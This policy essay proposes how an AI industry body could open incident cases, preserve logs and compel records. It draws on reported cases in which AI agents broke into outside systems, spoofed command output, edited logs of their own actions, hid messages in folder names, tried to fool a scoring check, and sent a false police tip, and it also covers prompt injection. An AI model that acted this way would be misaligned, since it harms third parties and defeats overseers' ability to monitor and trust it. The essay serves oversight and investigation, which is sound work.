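Unlike METR, permanent investigators would not depend on a member's invitation, and Thomas expects full-time staff who report to the board to become loyal to the body. But most of them would come from the members, and many could expect to go back. The Washington Times (2024) noted a similar problem with a federal cyber review board, since experts in that field move between the government and private companies. AI researchers also often own shares in a former employer, which can be hard to sell while the company is private. An investigator with such shares should stay off cases about that company and its rivals. The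 body could also require investigators to wait a year or two before joining a company they investigated, although this would make hiring harder.

Members could also lend staff to the body. Thomas would limit these secondments to the technical committees that draft rules, which seems right, because an engineer on loan from one laboratory should not read the logs of another laboratory's unreleased model. Recusing only employees of the company under investigation would leave its competitors' employees on the case, so the body should keep all seconded staff out of investigations.

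Thomas separates enforcement staff from the people who design tests, but he does not provide for a separate group of incident investigators. Such a group would need to be independent of both. Engineers will say less to investigators who also recommend fines. Test designers would have a conflict of interest, because a badly designed test can contribute to an incident, and they would then be investigating their own work.

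The investigators should therefore have their own chief, who reports to the independent governors. This would not reassure every witness, since findings and fines would still come from the same organisation.

### How the NTSB uses company experts

Keeping members' staff off the investigating team usually excludes the people who best understand the model, because they work for the company that built it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has the same problem with aircraft and deals with it through its party system. After a crash, the investigator in charge invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to become parties to the investigation. These usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes part by law. A party must send technical specialists and cannot send lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents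 people claiming damages.

The specialists join working groups, each led by an NTSB employee and assigned one subject, such as the engines. They help collect and check the facts. NTSB staff then write the analysis without the parties, and the board members vote on the probable cause. A party can submit proposed findings, but the board can reject them.

Parties also agree not to release information about the investigation without permission. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal car crash because the company had published details of the case. When Boeing discussed an open investigation with reporters in 2024, the NTSB let it remain a party but cut off its access to the material the investigation was producing.

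The system still gives companies some influence. In a review for the NTSB around 2000, the research organisation RAND warned that parties facing lawsuits over a crash have a stake in the findings. It advised the NTSB to make more use of independent experts.

An AI body could copy most of this. After the Hugging Face breach, the parties would have been OpenAI, Hugging Face and perhaps the maker of the software service that the agents exploited. OpenAI's researchers could have explained the data, much as they did for METR, but OpenAI would not have been allowed to choose which questions the report covered. Rival developers would stay out unless their own models or tools were involved. The body could get independent expertise from groups such as METR and Redwood.

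### A government board instead

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board brought officials and private experts together to review major computer security incidents. The Trump administration abolished it in January 2025, partly to cut costs, ExecutiveGov reported. No statute required the board to exist, so the acting homeland security secretary could end its work with a memo.

Two bills would create a successor by statute. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members, and the Senate would confirm them. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* presents the board as a response to the conflict of interest when AI companies investigate their own breaches. The board would have no regulatory power, but it could subpoena witnesses and evidence and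 would have to publish its findings and recommendations.

Markey's board would cover major cybersecurity incidents in federal civilian systems and elsewhere, particularly in critical infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov. It would also examine near misses and failures of regulatory oversight, so it could presumably investigate the AI body itself. Organisations and individuals could report near misses to it voluntarily, through a system that removes identifying details.

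Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* explains that it would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. The board would identify root causes and recommend changes, but it could not regulate companies or assign civil or criminal liability.

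ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that this board would publish its criteria for selecting incidents and could open an investigation only if a majority of its members voted for it. Publishing the criteria is a good idea because outsiders could then ask why the board passed over a case. Requiring a vote is riskier, because records can disappear while members debate and a majority could quietly decline an investigation that would embarrass the government.

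Mackenzie Arnold and co-author Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), want a new federal investigative agency, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). Their proposal would set clear triggers for an investigation, compel evidence, and have a single agency take the lead. LawAI reported that Arnold said at a panel on the recent breaches that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and called for more visibility into how companies use models internally.

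A government board would solve the funding conflict because the companies it investigates would not fund it, but it would depend on the president and Congress. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably remove its members at will, and in 2025 Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown. Congress could cut its budget. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their supporters will have to introduce them again.

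The other weakness is that such a board could only recommend changes. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators a year later that a bill requiring better equipment for broadcasting and receiving aircraft positions would have prevented the accident. The Senate had passed the bill in December 2025, but the House had not yet voted on it, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). Even if the House passed it, some of the changes would have to wait for the FAA to write rules.

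### Dividing the cases

Congress could create both bodies so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The government board would lead when someone has died or been seriously injured, when agents have entered government systems or critical infrastructure, or when the AI body's rules or tests may have contributed. The AI body would lead on near misses, incidents during training and internal use, and problems that recur across its members. These cases will be more frequent, and investigating them requires people who work with frontier models every day.

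The board should also be able to take over any other case. The Hugging Face breach did not injure anyone, so the AI body would have led that investigation by default. But the breach was so prominent and awkward for one large member that a government board would have had good reason to take over.

When the board leads an investigation, the AI body could take part as the FAA does in a crash investigation. It would then have a fixed period to propose a rule based on the board's recommendations or explain publicly why it would not. If Congress never creates a board, the supervisor could take the cases reserved for the board.

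The statute would have to settle which investigator goes first. The NTSB has priority over other federal agencies, but it gives way to the FBI if the U.S. attorney general finds that a crash may have been an intentional crime. States can also open their own investigations. On 24 August, two days before METR published its report, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the same breach. A lead investigator could coordinate with the states, but only Congress could require them to wait. Meanwhile, a company's lawyers might advise its engineers to say as little as possible to everyone.

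### What counts as an incident

The AI body also needs a rule for when it must or may open a case. There is little agreement to build on. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' safety frameworks differ in how they escalate a risk, and found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

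The best starting point is the guidance that the US agencies CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published on 16 October 2026. As the National Law Review summarises it, a control incident requires significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Those limits may define the task or keep humans able to oversee it. A near miss only has to create an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of such an incident.

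In a control incident the AI system causes the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. An event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include contacting outsiders, moving machinery in unauthorised ways and making unauthorised financial transactions.

Under the definition, an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent reads and obeys them, a technique called prompt injection, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. They do the same if somebody has deliberately built a hidden trigger for bad behaviour into the model. Excluding these cases makes sense if the aim is to study agents that depart from their instructions on their own.

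Excluding incidents that involve an attacker would cause trouble as a condition for opening a case. Investigators often cannot know on the first day whether an attacker was involved, and a company could avoid a case by suggesting that one was. Also, if a web page can take over an agent, other developers need to know why the safeguards failed.

The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply even without an attacker. Anthropic told Claude during its tests that it had no internet access, and the prompt set no limits on what the model could enter. Claude therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. This could be seen as following instructions, or as breaking an implicit limit, because the operator obviously did not want Claude to attack strangers. The Institute's view is closer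 to the second, and it calls the behaviour a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition. A trigger based on whether the system's owner had given permission would avoid this dispute.

A trigger based only on harm would miss too much. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* tests the Hugging Face breach against the EU's definition of a serious incident. The closest match is "serious harm to property", but property here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The European Commission tries to work around this poor fit in its guidelines.

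*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, recommends covering near misses as well. It also recommends that reporting laws include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and calls for mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The events at OpenAI support Kara's argument, since they began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

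The main objection is the number of reports. A single test can involve thousands of agents, and investigators would get more reports than they could handle if every blocked attempt to reach the internet counted as a near miss. Members could therefore report minor events in batches, and the body could fully investigate only a few of them. Serious events seem much rarer. Anthropic's search of its own test logs found about one intrusion for every 47,000 logs, but that is only one company's figure, and the rate could rise as agents become more capable.

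### A sample rule

The following rule is one way to combine these points:

1. The chief investigator must open a case within 24 hours of learning that an agent has probably done any of the following, whether in training, testing, internal use or a released product:
   - entered a computer system or account outside the company without the owner's permission;
   - disabled or taken control of a system that the company uses to confine or monitor agents;
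   - copied a model's weights to a place that the company does not control;
   - contributed to a death or serious injury.
2. The chief investigator may open a case about:
   - any other control incident or near miss;
   - an agent's action that deceived a public authority or harmed someone outside the company, even if no control failed;
   - a series of similar minor events, at one member or at several.
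3. If somebody has compromised a system that agents could reach, the investigator presumes that an agent did it until the evidence shows otherwise.
4. The chief investigator cannot refuse a case because an attacker may have directed the agent.
5. Only the chief investigator can decline or close a case, and must give the supervisor written reasons. The supervisor can order the investigator to open or reopen it.

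The automatic grounds depend on facts that a company can usually establish quickly. None requires judging the agent's motive, and only the last requires judging harm. The deadline is short because evidence disappears, as the gaps in METR's transcripts showed. Opening a case could at first mean only assigning one investigator and ordering the company to preserve its records. If the event proves trivial, the investigator can close the case within days.

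The fifth clause follows the NASD settlement, which left the staff to choose cases. It also lets the supervisor deal with an investigator who is too friendly to the members. Neither the members nor the industry governors could stop a case.

The rule would work only if all members had to report the same kinds of events. A company free to describe an escape as a software fault could keep the investigators from hearing about it.

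### Applying the rule

In the Hugging Face case, the sighting of 26 May falls under the discretionary grounds, because an agent had reached the internet without permission but OpenAI's staff had not seen it enter anyone else's system. A busy investigator might not have opened a case. The alarm of 27 June concerned similar activity, so the clause on repeated events would have given the investigator a second reason to open one.

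The takeover of the software service, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, would have opened a case automatically. Under the third clause, the investigator would have presumed that agents were responsible. GovAI's brief calls for more reliable ways to trace actions to particular agents, which would make such a presumption easier to confirm or reject.

An open case would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from resuming its tests. It might have led someone to connect the May sighting with the July takeover, but nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

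The attack meets the first automatic ground. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) recounts a Reuters report of a related intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. That intrusion meets the same ground, and investigators would treat the two as one case. Anthropic's three intrusions also qualify because the systems' owners had not given permission, despite the argument over what Claude had been told.

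LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several other incidents that OpenAI later disclosed. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki to use as a covert message board and broke into a nonpublic Medicare portal of the Australian government. Both incidents would open a case automatically, and the government board would have a claim to the second. The agents also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. If they did so without entering an outside system, the leak would count as harm to people outside the company, for which opening a case is discretionary.

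Agents can also do damage without breaking into anything. Suppose an agent that helps people with visa forms submits a false answer. The user gave it permission to use the government's website, so no automatic ground applies. If the user told it to lie, the incident is misuse by a person and probably not a control incident. If the agent made the answer up, the investigator could open a case because the agent deceived a public authority. One invented answer would rarely justify a case, but hundreds from the same model would, since each applicant could lose a visa over a statement they never made.

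A false police tip is more urgent. Suppose an agent sorting a company's email reports an innocent employee to the police without being asked to by the company. This fits the agencies' example of unauthorised contact with outsiders, and the investigator should normally open a case, though the rule leaves that to their discretion. If officers injure the employee, the investigator must open one. If it turns out that an attacker planted the instruction in one of the emails, the federal definition would exclude the event, but under the fourth clause the investigator would still examine why the agent obeyed.

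In both examples, the company that operates the agent may be a small firm that rents a member's model but has not joined the AI body itself. The body could question the developer about the model, but it might have no power to obtain the logs of what the agent did if they belong to the operator.

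## Collecting and reading the logs

Some logs may also be out of reach because several companies usually hold the records of a single incident. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the message board, while Hugging Face had the logs of its own servers. In Anthropic's case, the outside evaluator that left the tests connected to the internet presumably had the network settings. An investigator has to know which records to request from each company, and has to request them before they are routinely deleted.

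### The records and what each can show

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are choices the developer made in training or design. Contextual factors are conditions the agent met during its task, such as vague instructions, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent noticed or interpreted information, made decisions or acted. The term describes only observable behaviour and does not assume that agents think as humans do.

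Investigators need different records for each group. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe the attack but omit the evidence needed to show why the assistant followed them. It may have failed to tell the attacker's instructions from the user's, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the chain of thought, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

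Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation, where investigators also look for causes in how an organisation works, but their list of records leaves out staff messages and decisions about risk. The AI body would need these because some of the main questions about OpenAI concern people who saw a warning and let the run continue. The table below adds them, along with the code that scores a test.

| Record | What it can show | What it can leave open |
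|---|---|---|
| Prompts and system instructions | The task and the limits the operator set | Limits the operator thought too obvious to write down |
| Chain of thought | A plan the agent wrote out before acting | Causes that never appeared in the text |
| Tool calls, including rejected ones | Each command and the reply to it | Whether the command shown is the one that ran |
| Messages between agents | How a method spread and which agents joined in | Messages on channels nobody has found |
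| Surrounding software and its settings | Which filters, tools and permissions were active | Changes that staff made without recording them |
| Scoring code | Which behaviour the test rewarded | What the agents expected the test to reward |
| Exact model version | Which training and safeguards the model had | Why that training led to the behaviour |
| Network and identity logs | Connections, accounts and credentials | Which files left, and who was really using an account |
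| Monitoring alerts | When the company could have known | Whether anybody read them |
| Staff messages and risk decisions | Who knew what, and why they went ahead | Conversations that left no record |

Agents can falsify some of these records. In one transcript METR describes, an agent appears to tell the computer to print "REAL" and then pause. The output came back at once and read "SPOOFTEST", because the agent had secretly run a different command. This forgery is easy to notice, but a more careful one could pass. To detect one, the investigator would have to compare the transcript with a record the agent could not write to, such as a network log. Agents also edited some logs of their own actions. Those logs were not the source of the transcripts, and METR saw no successful change to the source in the week it studied.

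The victim's logs are especially useful for this comparison, since neither the agent nor its developer normally controls them. An executive of the security company Mitiga makes this argument in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and complains that the October federal guidance leaves out identity records, which cover the accounts, keys and tokens an agent uses to act on other systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the guidance does omit these records.

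If a person lends an agent their credentials, the systems it enters log the person's identity instead of the agent's, as the security vendor Kovrr warns. Giving every agent its own credentials solves this, but only if the company does it before the incident. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue the keys, service accounts and delegated permissions of their AI systems in advance. Network logs may show how much data left a company but not which files it came from. IBM's *They stole… what?* explains that operating systems such as Windows often leave file-level logging off by default because it takes up too much storage and slows the machine.

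METR reported its understanding that OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents tried to fool, but it could not confirm this. An investigator with the scoring code and its settings could do so in an afternoon.

To explain how a model came to behave as it did, an investigator needs records of its training as well as records from the days of the incident. METR's proposal for independent investigations, as The Decoder describes it, includes asking whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Answering this would require the training data, the reward signals and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate stages. METR admits that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

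### How far to trust a chain of thought

An agent's chain of thought sometimes comes close to a confession, though investigators can't assume it is one. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. Most of what METR learned about why the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face also came from their chains of thought.

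But research that the three cite has found that the reasoning a model writes does not always match the process that led to its answer. It has also found that if developers penalise a model during training for writing about cheating, the model may learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping.

An agent's written reasoning is more useful as evidence when it incriminates the agent than when it doesn't. If an agent writes that it will enter another company's server and then does so, the plan and the action support each other. If it enters the server without having written such a plan, the omission is only weak evidence that it got there by accident. The investigator should ask whether the developer ever trained the model on the content of its reasoning, because that would make the omission even weaker evidence. The investigator should also check whether the log contains the raw reasoning or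 a summary.

An agent's motives are even harder to establish. Investigators can treat the reason an agent gives for an action as a hypothesis and test it against what the agent did next, or by replay if the model is still available.

### What the federal guidance says about evidence

The October guidance that defined control incidents lists ten key practices and contains the most specific federal advice so far on evidence from AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want companies to preserve the model's weights and checkpoints, the environments in which agents ran, the logs of those environments and the network, and the actions and tool calls that the system rejected. Rejected calls are easy to overlook, but they can show what an agent tried before it found a way past the restrictions.

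Logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent did and how it reasoned. Agents should have no access to the logs or the monitoring software. When a company analyses an incident, humans should verify the key facts, and models from outside the family under investigation should cross-check them. METR's August investigation would not have met that last recommendation, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agents that included GPT-5.6 Sol.

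The practices are voluntary, and companies need to preserve evidence only "to the extent necessary to investigate the incident", in the law firm's summary. A company that considers an event minor can therefore decide that it needs to preserve little. The practices are also aimed mainly at agents in training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as singling out agents "with reduced safeguards" that have not yet been released. The AI body could make the practices mandatory, extend them to products in use, and let the investigator decide how much evidence companies must preserve.

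NIST's workshop report, IR 8621, summarises a 14 May meeting of more than 400 participants and covers problems more than solutions. In their opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause. Logging designed for attacks may not be enough for such harm. According to ExecutiveGov, participants said that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts can miss an agent's unauthorised actions or a change in a model's behaviour. They wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning logs of the agent's reasoning and execution. They also pointed out that an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident and have only the original logs to work from.

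The report also covers evidence that cloud providers, resellers and other vendors may control. Participants recommended contracts that include audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence. An SRO could require each member to put these terms into its contracts with evaluators, cloud providers and the businesses that rent its models. A small operator would then have a contractual duty to keep its agents' logs even if it never joined the AI body.

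According to MeriTalk, participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST intends to examine how logging should change for AI and may update SP 800-92, its guide to log management, but has set no deadline. The guide has had no meaningful update in two decades, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*, so the AI body should probably not wait for one.

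### From the preservation notice to the first request

The investigator sends the member a preservation notice on the day a case opens. The notice requires the member to suspend automatic deletion, lists the types of record in the table above and covers a period that starts well before the known event. For the Hugging Face breach, a notice that began with the first day of the attack would not have covered the sighting in May. The investigator should also send notices to contractors and victims, although for companies outside the body's authority a notice would be only a request.

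A notice to preserve logs cannot recover those a company has already deleted. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default.

Such periods look short beside the delays in this year's incidents. TechRadar lists three of them:

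- A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.
- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there.
- Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies.

According to the article, logs are often deleted after 90 days, which may be before a victim hears about the incident. Of the three delays, only Google's was longer than 90 days, but Australian officials would have had just six days left to save their logs.

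US federal agencies have to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve, which would have covered all three cases. The White House budget office set these periods in May, replacing a requirement of twelve months of active storage and eighteen of cold storage for priority logs. It concluded that keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The rule does not bind private companies, but twelve months would be a reasonable minimum for agents in tests and internal use. Logs of customers' conversations could have a shorter default because they raise privacy concerns. Ezell and colleagues would keep logs longer when agents handle money, use people's accounts or work with dangerous information.

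The member then preserves the model and its environment by copying the weights, the surrounding software, the scoring code, the settings and the versions of every tool as they were during the incident. If agents are still attacking someone, the member should stop them first. It should still copy a compromised system before rebuilding it, because a rebuild like the one OpenAI carried out in early July can erase the traces. The weights can stay with the member in encrypted form if somebody holds the key and the body can later order a replay.

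Next the company computes a hash of every file. A hash is a short string that a standard formula derives from the file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different string. The company immediately sends the list of hashes to the body, which reveals nothing about the contents. If the investigator receives a file weeks later and its hash matches the list, nobody has altered it since. Each time somebody copies or moves a file, a custody record should list the person, the time and the hash.

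A hash cannot show that a file was accurate when the hash was made. For example, a hash of OpenAI's copy of the message board could not have ruled out changes that agents made before OpenAI copied it. In a checklist, the training organisation SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody tampered with its files or could only report finding no evidence of tampering.

A company can prove that its old log entries are unaltered if it hashes its logs continuously. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry invalidates every later hash. If the company deposits the latest hash with the AI body every hour, an agent that seized the log server could not change entries more than an hour old without detection. It could still falsify new entries. This system has to be in place before an incident, so the body would need to require it of all members.

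The company also prepares an index that lists every set of records, the system that produced it, the period it covers, the number of entries, known gaps, and anything already deleted. Without one, METR could not judge how complete its first transcripts were. The investigator can check the index against figures from elsewhere in the company. For example, if the software that launches agents recorded 20,000 starts and the index lists 19,000 transcripts, someone has to explain the difference.

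The index should also describe the condition of the records. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) lists problems that can make a log useless, such as late data, missing details, unreliable time stamps and entries that software has reduced to summaries. An investigator can check for these problems on the first day by opening a few entries from each set.

Detailed requests make sense only after that. Each request should contain a rule that anybody could apply, such as "every agent that read or wrote in this folder between these dates". If the investigator asks for "relevant" transcripts, an employee decides which ones are relevant, and the investigator never sees the rest.

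### Three ways to get at the records

The company could send copies to the AI body. Investigators could then search them for as long as they liked, with their own software and with AI models from another developer. But the copies may be incomplete. An export may drop time stamps, attachments or rejected tool calls, and a company may leave out a whole system that nobody asked about. Investigators would find the gaps by comparing the copies with the hashes and the index, and by tracing known events through them. METR found the gaps in its transcripts this way when it checked 15 messages.

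Some records are too sensitive or too large to leave the company. Investigators could read these in a secure room on its premises, with engineers nearby to explain them. Ezell and colleagues suggest such on-site access when an incident is severe enough, or special connections that let investigators examine the model from outside. Investigators working on-site have less time and depend on the company's search tools. A tool may leave out records that the investigator's account has no permission to see, or stop after the first 10,000 results, without displaying a warning. Investigators can check for this by searching for events they already know about from the victim's logs. If those events don't appear, the tool is leaving out records, whether or not anyone intended it to. The investigators should also get a written list of the permissions on their accounts.

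The third option is for the investigator to write a query and watch an employee run it on the company's live systems. This can cover far more data than a copy or a room, including staff messages across the whole company, and most of that data stays with the company. But a query finds only what the investigator thinks to search for. An investigator looking for agents' messages might have searched every chat system at OpenAI and found nothing, because the agents wrote their messages as the names of folders in a store of software packages. Someone browsing the records could have found them by chance.

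An employee acting in good faith can also query the wrong database or leave an old filter on. To catch such mistakes, the investigator should record the exact query, the system, the time and the number of results, and then have a different employee repeat the query. The investigator should also recheck any query that returns no results or a total that differs from the index.

For a large case, it would make sense to combine all three methods. Observed queries would show which systems hold traces of the incident. The body would take copies of the central logs, and its investigators would examine the model and anything too confidential to copy in the secure room.

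### Finding 70 messages among 70,000

Suppose that 70 of the roughly 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case, or one in 1,000, are relevant, for instance because they show how the plan to attack first came up. If an investigator reads a random sample of *n* items, the chance of missing all 70 is about 0.999^*n*, which is 37% for 1,000 items and 5% for 3,000.

A sample of 3,000 has a 5% risk of containing no relevant messages. On average it would contain three of the 70, and an investigator could hardly reconstruct a plan from three. To find half of the 70 by reading at random, the investigator would have to read about half of the archive.

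Random sampling is more likely to miss rarer events. A random sample of 3,000 of Anthropic's 141,000 test logs would have had about a 94% chance of missing all three intrusions.

Random samples work much better for measuring something common. METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, so the true share of traceable messages was probably between 86% and 97%. In another of METR's samples, 9 of 30 agents had at some point received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. The true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, which is less precise but enough to show that the coordinator mattered.

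Investigators have to search for rare messages. They can start from known facts, such as the time of the break-in, the stolen credentials or the names of the victim's servers, and then follow each agent involved backwards through its messages. Keywords are of limited help because the agents developed their own vocabulary. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen a solution obtained by cheating, so a search for "cheat" would miss a message that used only "poisoned". METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned on its third visit that it was an agent's name.

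An AI model can search by meaning instead. Investigators describe what they are looking for and label a few hundred messages by hand. The model then rates all 70,000, and people read everything above a certain score. The ratings will contain errors. METR's classifier was so poor at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that METR merged the two categories in one of its charts.

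Investigators can estimate how many relevant messages a search missed by reading a random sample of those it rejected. Suppose the model flags 2,000 messages and people confirm that 50 of these are relevant. The investigators then read a random 3,000 of the 68,000 rejected messages and find nothing relevant. If there were 66 relevant messages among those rejected, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The investigators can therefore be fairly confident that the search missed no more than about 66, but it may still have found fewer than half of the relevant messages.

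Comparing two searches can give a tighter estimate of how many relevant messages were missed. Suppose a keyword search finds 40 relevant messages, a model-assisted search finds 35, and 28 appear in both. The model-assisted search found 28 of the 40 messages from the keyword search, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all relevant messages, the total is 35 divided by 0.7, or 50. The two searches together found 47, so about three are missing.

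This calculation assumes that the searches fail independently. If agents disguised some messages well enough to escape both searches, the true number missing is higher than three. Investigators can also check for this by picking events from the victim's logs, working out which agents must have caused them, and seeing whether the search found the messages in which those agents discussed the events. No estimate covers messages that were never in the archive, and METR knew that the agents also used other, smaller message boards.

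Investigators may not be able to trust the AI model that searches the logs. One of the investigators wrote, in a post archived by The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect their AI assistants to sabotage the work, but that understanding such incidents was likely to get harder. Transcripts may also contain text that manipulates the model reading them. The October guidance tells companies to expect such text in anything their monitors read, and an investigator's model reads the same material.

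Help Net Security reports that CISA's logging guide treats the output of AI tools as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. An AI industry body could adopt the same rule. Investigators could use a model's summary to find a passage, but a person would have to read the original before the body relied on that passage in a finding. Investigators could also test the model by mixing transcripts that people have already analysed, including some with known deceptions, into the ones it reads and counting how many deceptions it misses.

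## The power to demand records and testimony

An investigator can run these checks only on records that the company hands over. If a company refuses, a government agency can issue a subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce documents or testify. FINRA is a private organisation and cannot issue one, so it relies on its Rule 8210, which makes answering its questions a condition of staying in the business. FINRA's *Information and Testimony Requests* describes the rule as the organisation's primary tool for getting the information an investigation needs.

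### What FINRA can demand

Under Rule 8210, FINRA's staff can require member firms, the people associated with them, and anyone else under FINRA's jurisdiction to answer questions, testify under oath at a place the staff choose, and let the staff inspect and copy their records. The request must concern a matter involved in the investigation, but FINRA's disciplinary decision in *Department of Enforcement v. Sebastian G. Bongiovanni* (May 2026) confirms that FINRA need not establish that the information is relevant or explain why it wants it.

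A firm can't avoid a request by storing its records elsewhere. The rule covers everything in a member's "possession, custody or control", and FINRA (2013) explains that a firm controls a record if it has the legal right, authority or ability to obtain it on demand. The rule therefore covers files that a service provider keeps for the firm, but normally not records that belong to an independent third party and are unrelated to the member's business.

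FINRA's members and their staff must answer its requests for information and testimony wherever they are in the world, according to FINRA's *Compliance With Information and Testimony Requests* (2025). JD Supra's *Mr. Worldwide* adds that foreign restrictions on data do not excuse a refusal. An AI body would need the same provision, since Google DeepMind, for one, has its headquarters in London.

Since 26 May 2026, FINRA has sent requests to firms through the online portal they already use for registration, as FINRA (2026) told the SEC it would. Individuals still receive requests by post or in person. A request to a firm counts as received once FINRA has sent it. If FINRA knows that the recipient has a lawyer in the matter, it sends the request to the lawyer. An AI body could use a similar portal, but each member should also name an officer who can receive demands at night and at weekends.

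FINRA explains in its answers to common questions that a recipient who finds a request too broad can complain to the employee who sent it and then to that employee's manager. FINRA does not require anyone to hand over documents protected by attorney-client privilege. No judge reviews the request at this stage. A recipient who still objects has to refuse, defend the refusal at a hearing, and risk losing the right to work in the industry.

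### From a missed deadline to a bar

FINRA's *9552. Failure to Provide Information or Keep Information Current* sets out a fast procedure for when someone does not respond to a request for information. Staff send a notice that the recipient will be suspended in 21 days. The recipient can avoid suspension by complying or delay it by requesting a hearing. A suspended person who does not ask FINRA to lift the suspension within three months of the notice is automatically barred from the industry.

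Expelling a firm has become harder. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. FINRA filed a rule change in response in June 2025, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*.

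The May decision shows how long the process can take. FINRA was investigating whether a broker had misstated his debts on a mortgage application and split up cash transactions to avoid bank reports. It sent the first request in May 2023. He partly answered that request and two more, then ignored the follow-ups of December 2023 and January 2024. After a death in his family, he asked for a 60-day pause, and FINRA gave him until the end of April. It sent the notice of suspension on 1 May, suspended him on 28 May and barred him on 5 August. After he appealed to the SEC, FINRA withdrew the bar and brought a full disciplinary case. That case ended in a new bar on 7 May 2026, almost three years after the first request.

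Even the fast procedure took three months. An AI body could not wait that long while the company kept running the model, so it would need a way to pressure the company into complying within days.

The broker never openly refused. He sent some of the records, promised others and finally claimed to have supplied everything. A large company with good lawyers would probably behave similarly, and partial answers can be hard to tell from honest ones. FINRA's guidelines make a bar the standard sanction for an individual who answers only in part, unless the person has substantially complied with the whole request. But FINRA also lets people correct an incomplete answer if they do so promptly. An AI body should also copy this allowance, since a company may discover a gap only when it checks its own answer, as OpenAI did with the transcripts it gave METR.

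### What an AI developer would lose

Rule 8210 works without a subpoena because a stockbroker cannot trade without FINRA's consent. FINRA can also credibly threaten to expel any one of its 3,000 firms, because that firm's customers can move to another. An AI body with a dozen members would find expulsion much harder, since it could shut off a model that hospitals, banks and government offices use every day. The member would know this and might not take the threat seriously.

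Even with compulsory membership, the body would therefore need sanctions it could realistically use. One is to delay the company's next model. In Thomas's design, every model must pass the body's tests before deployment, so the body could refuse to complete them until the company had answered. This threat would be much stronger just before a launch than just after one.
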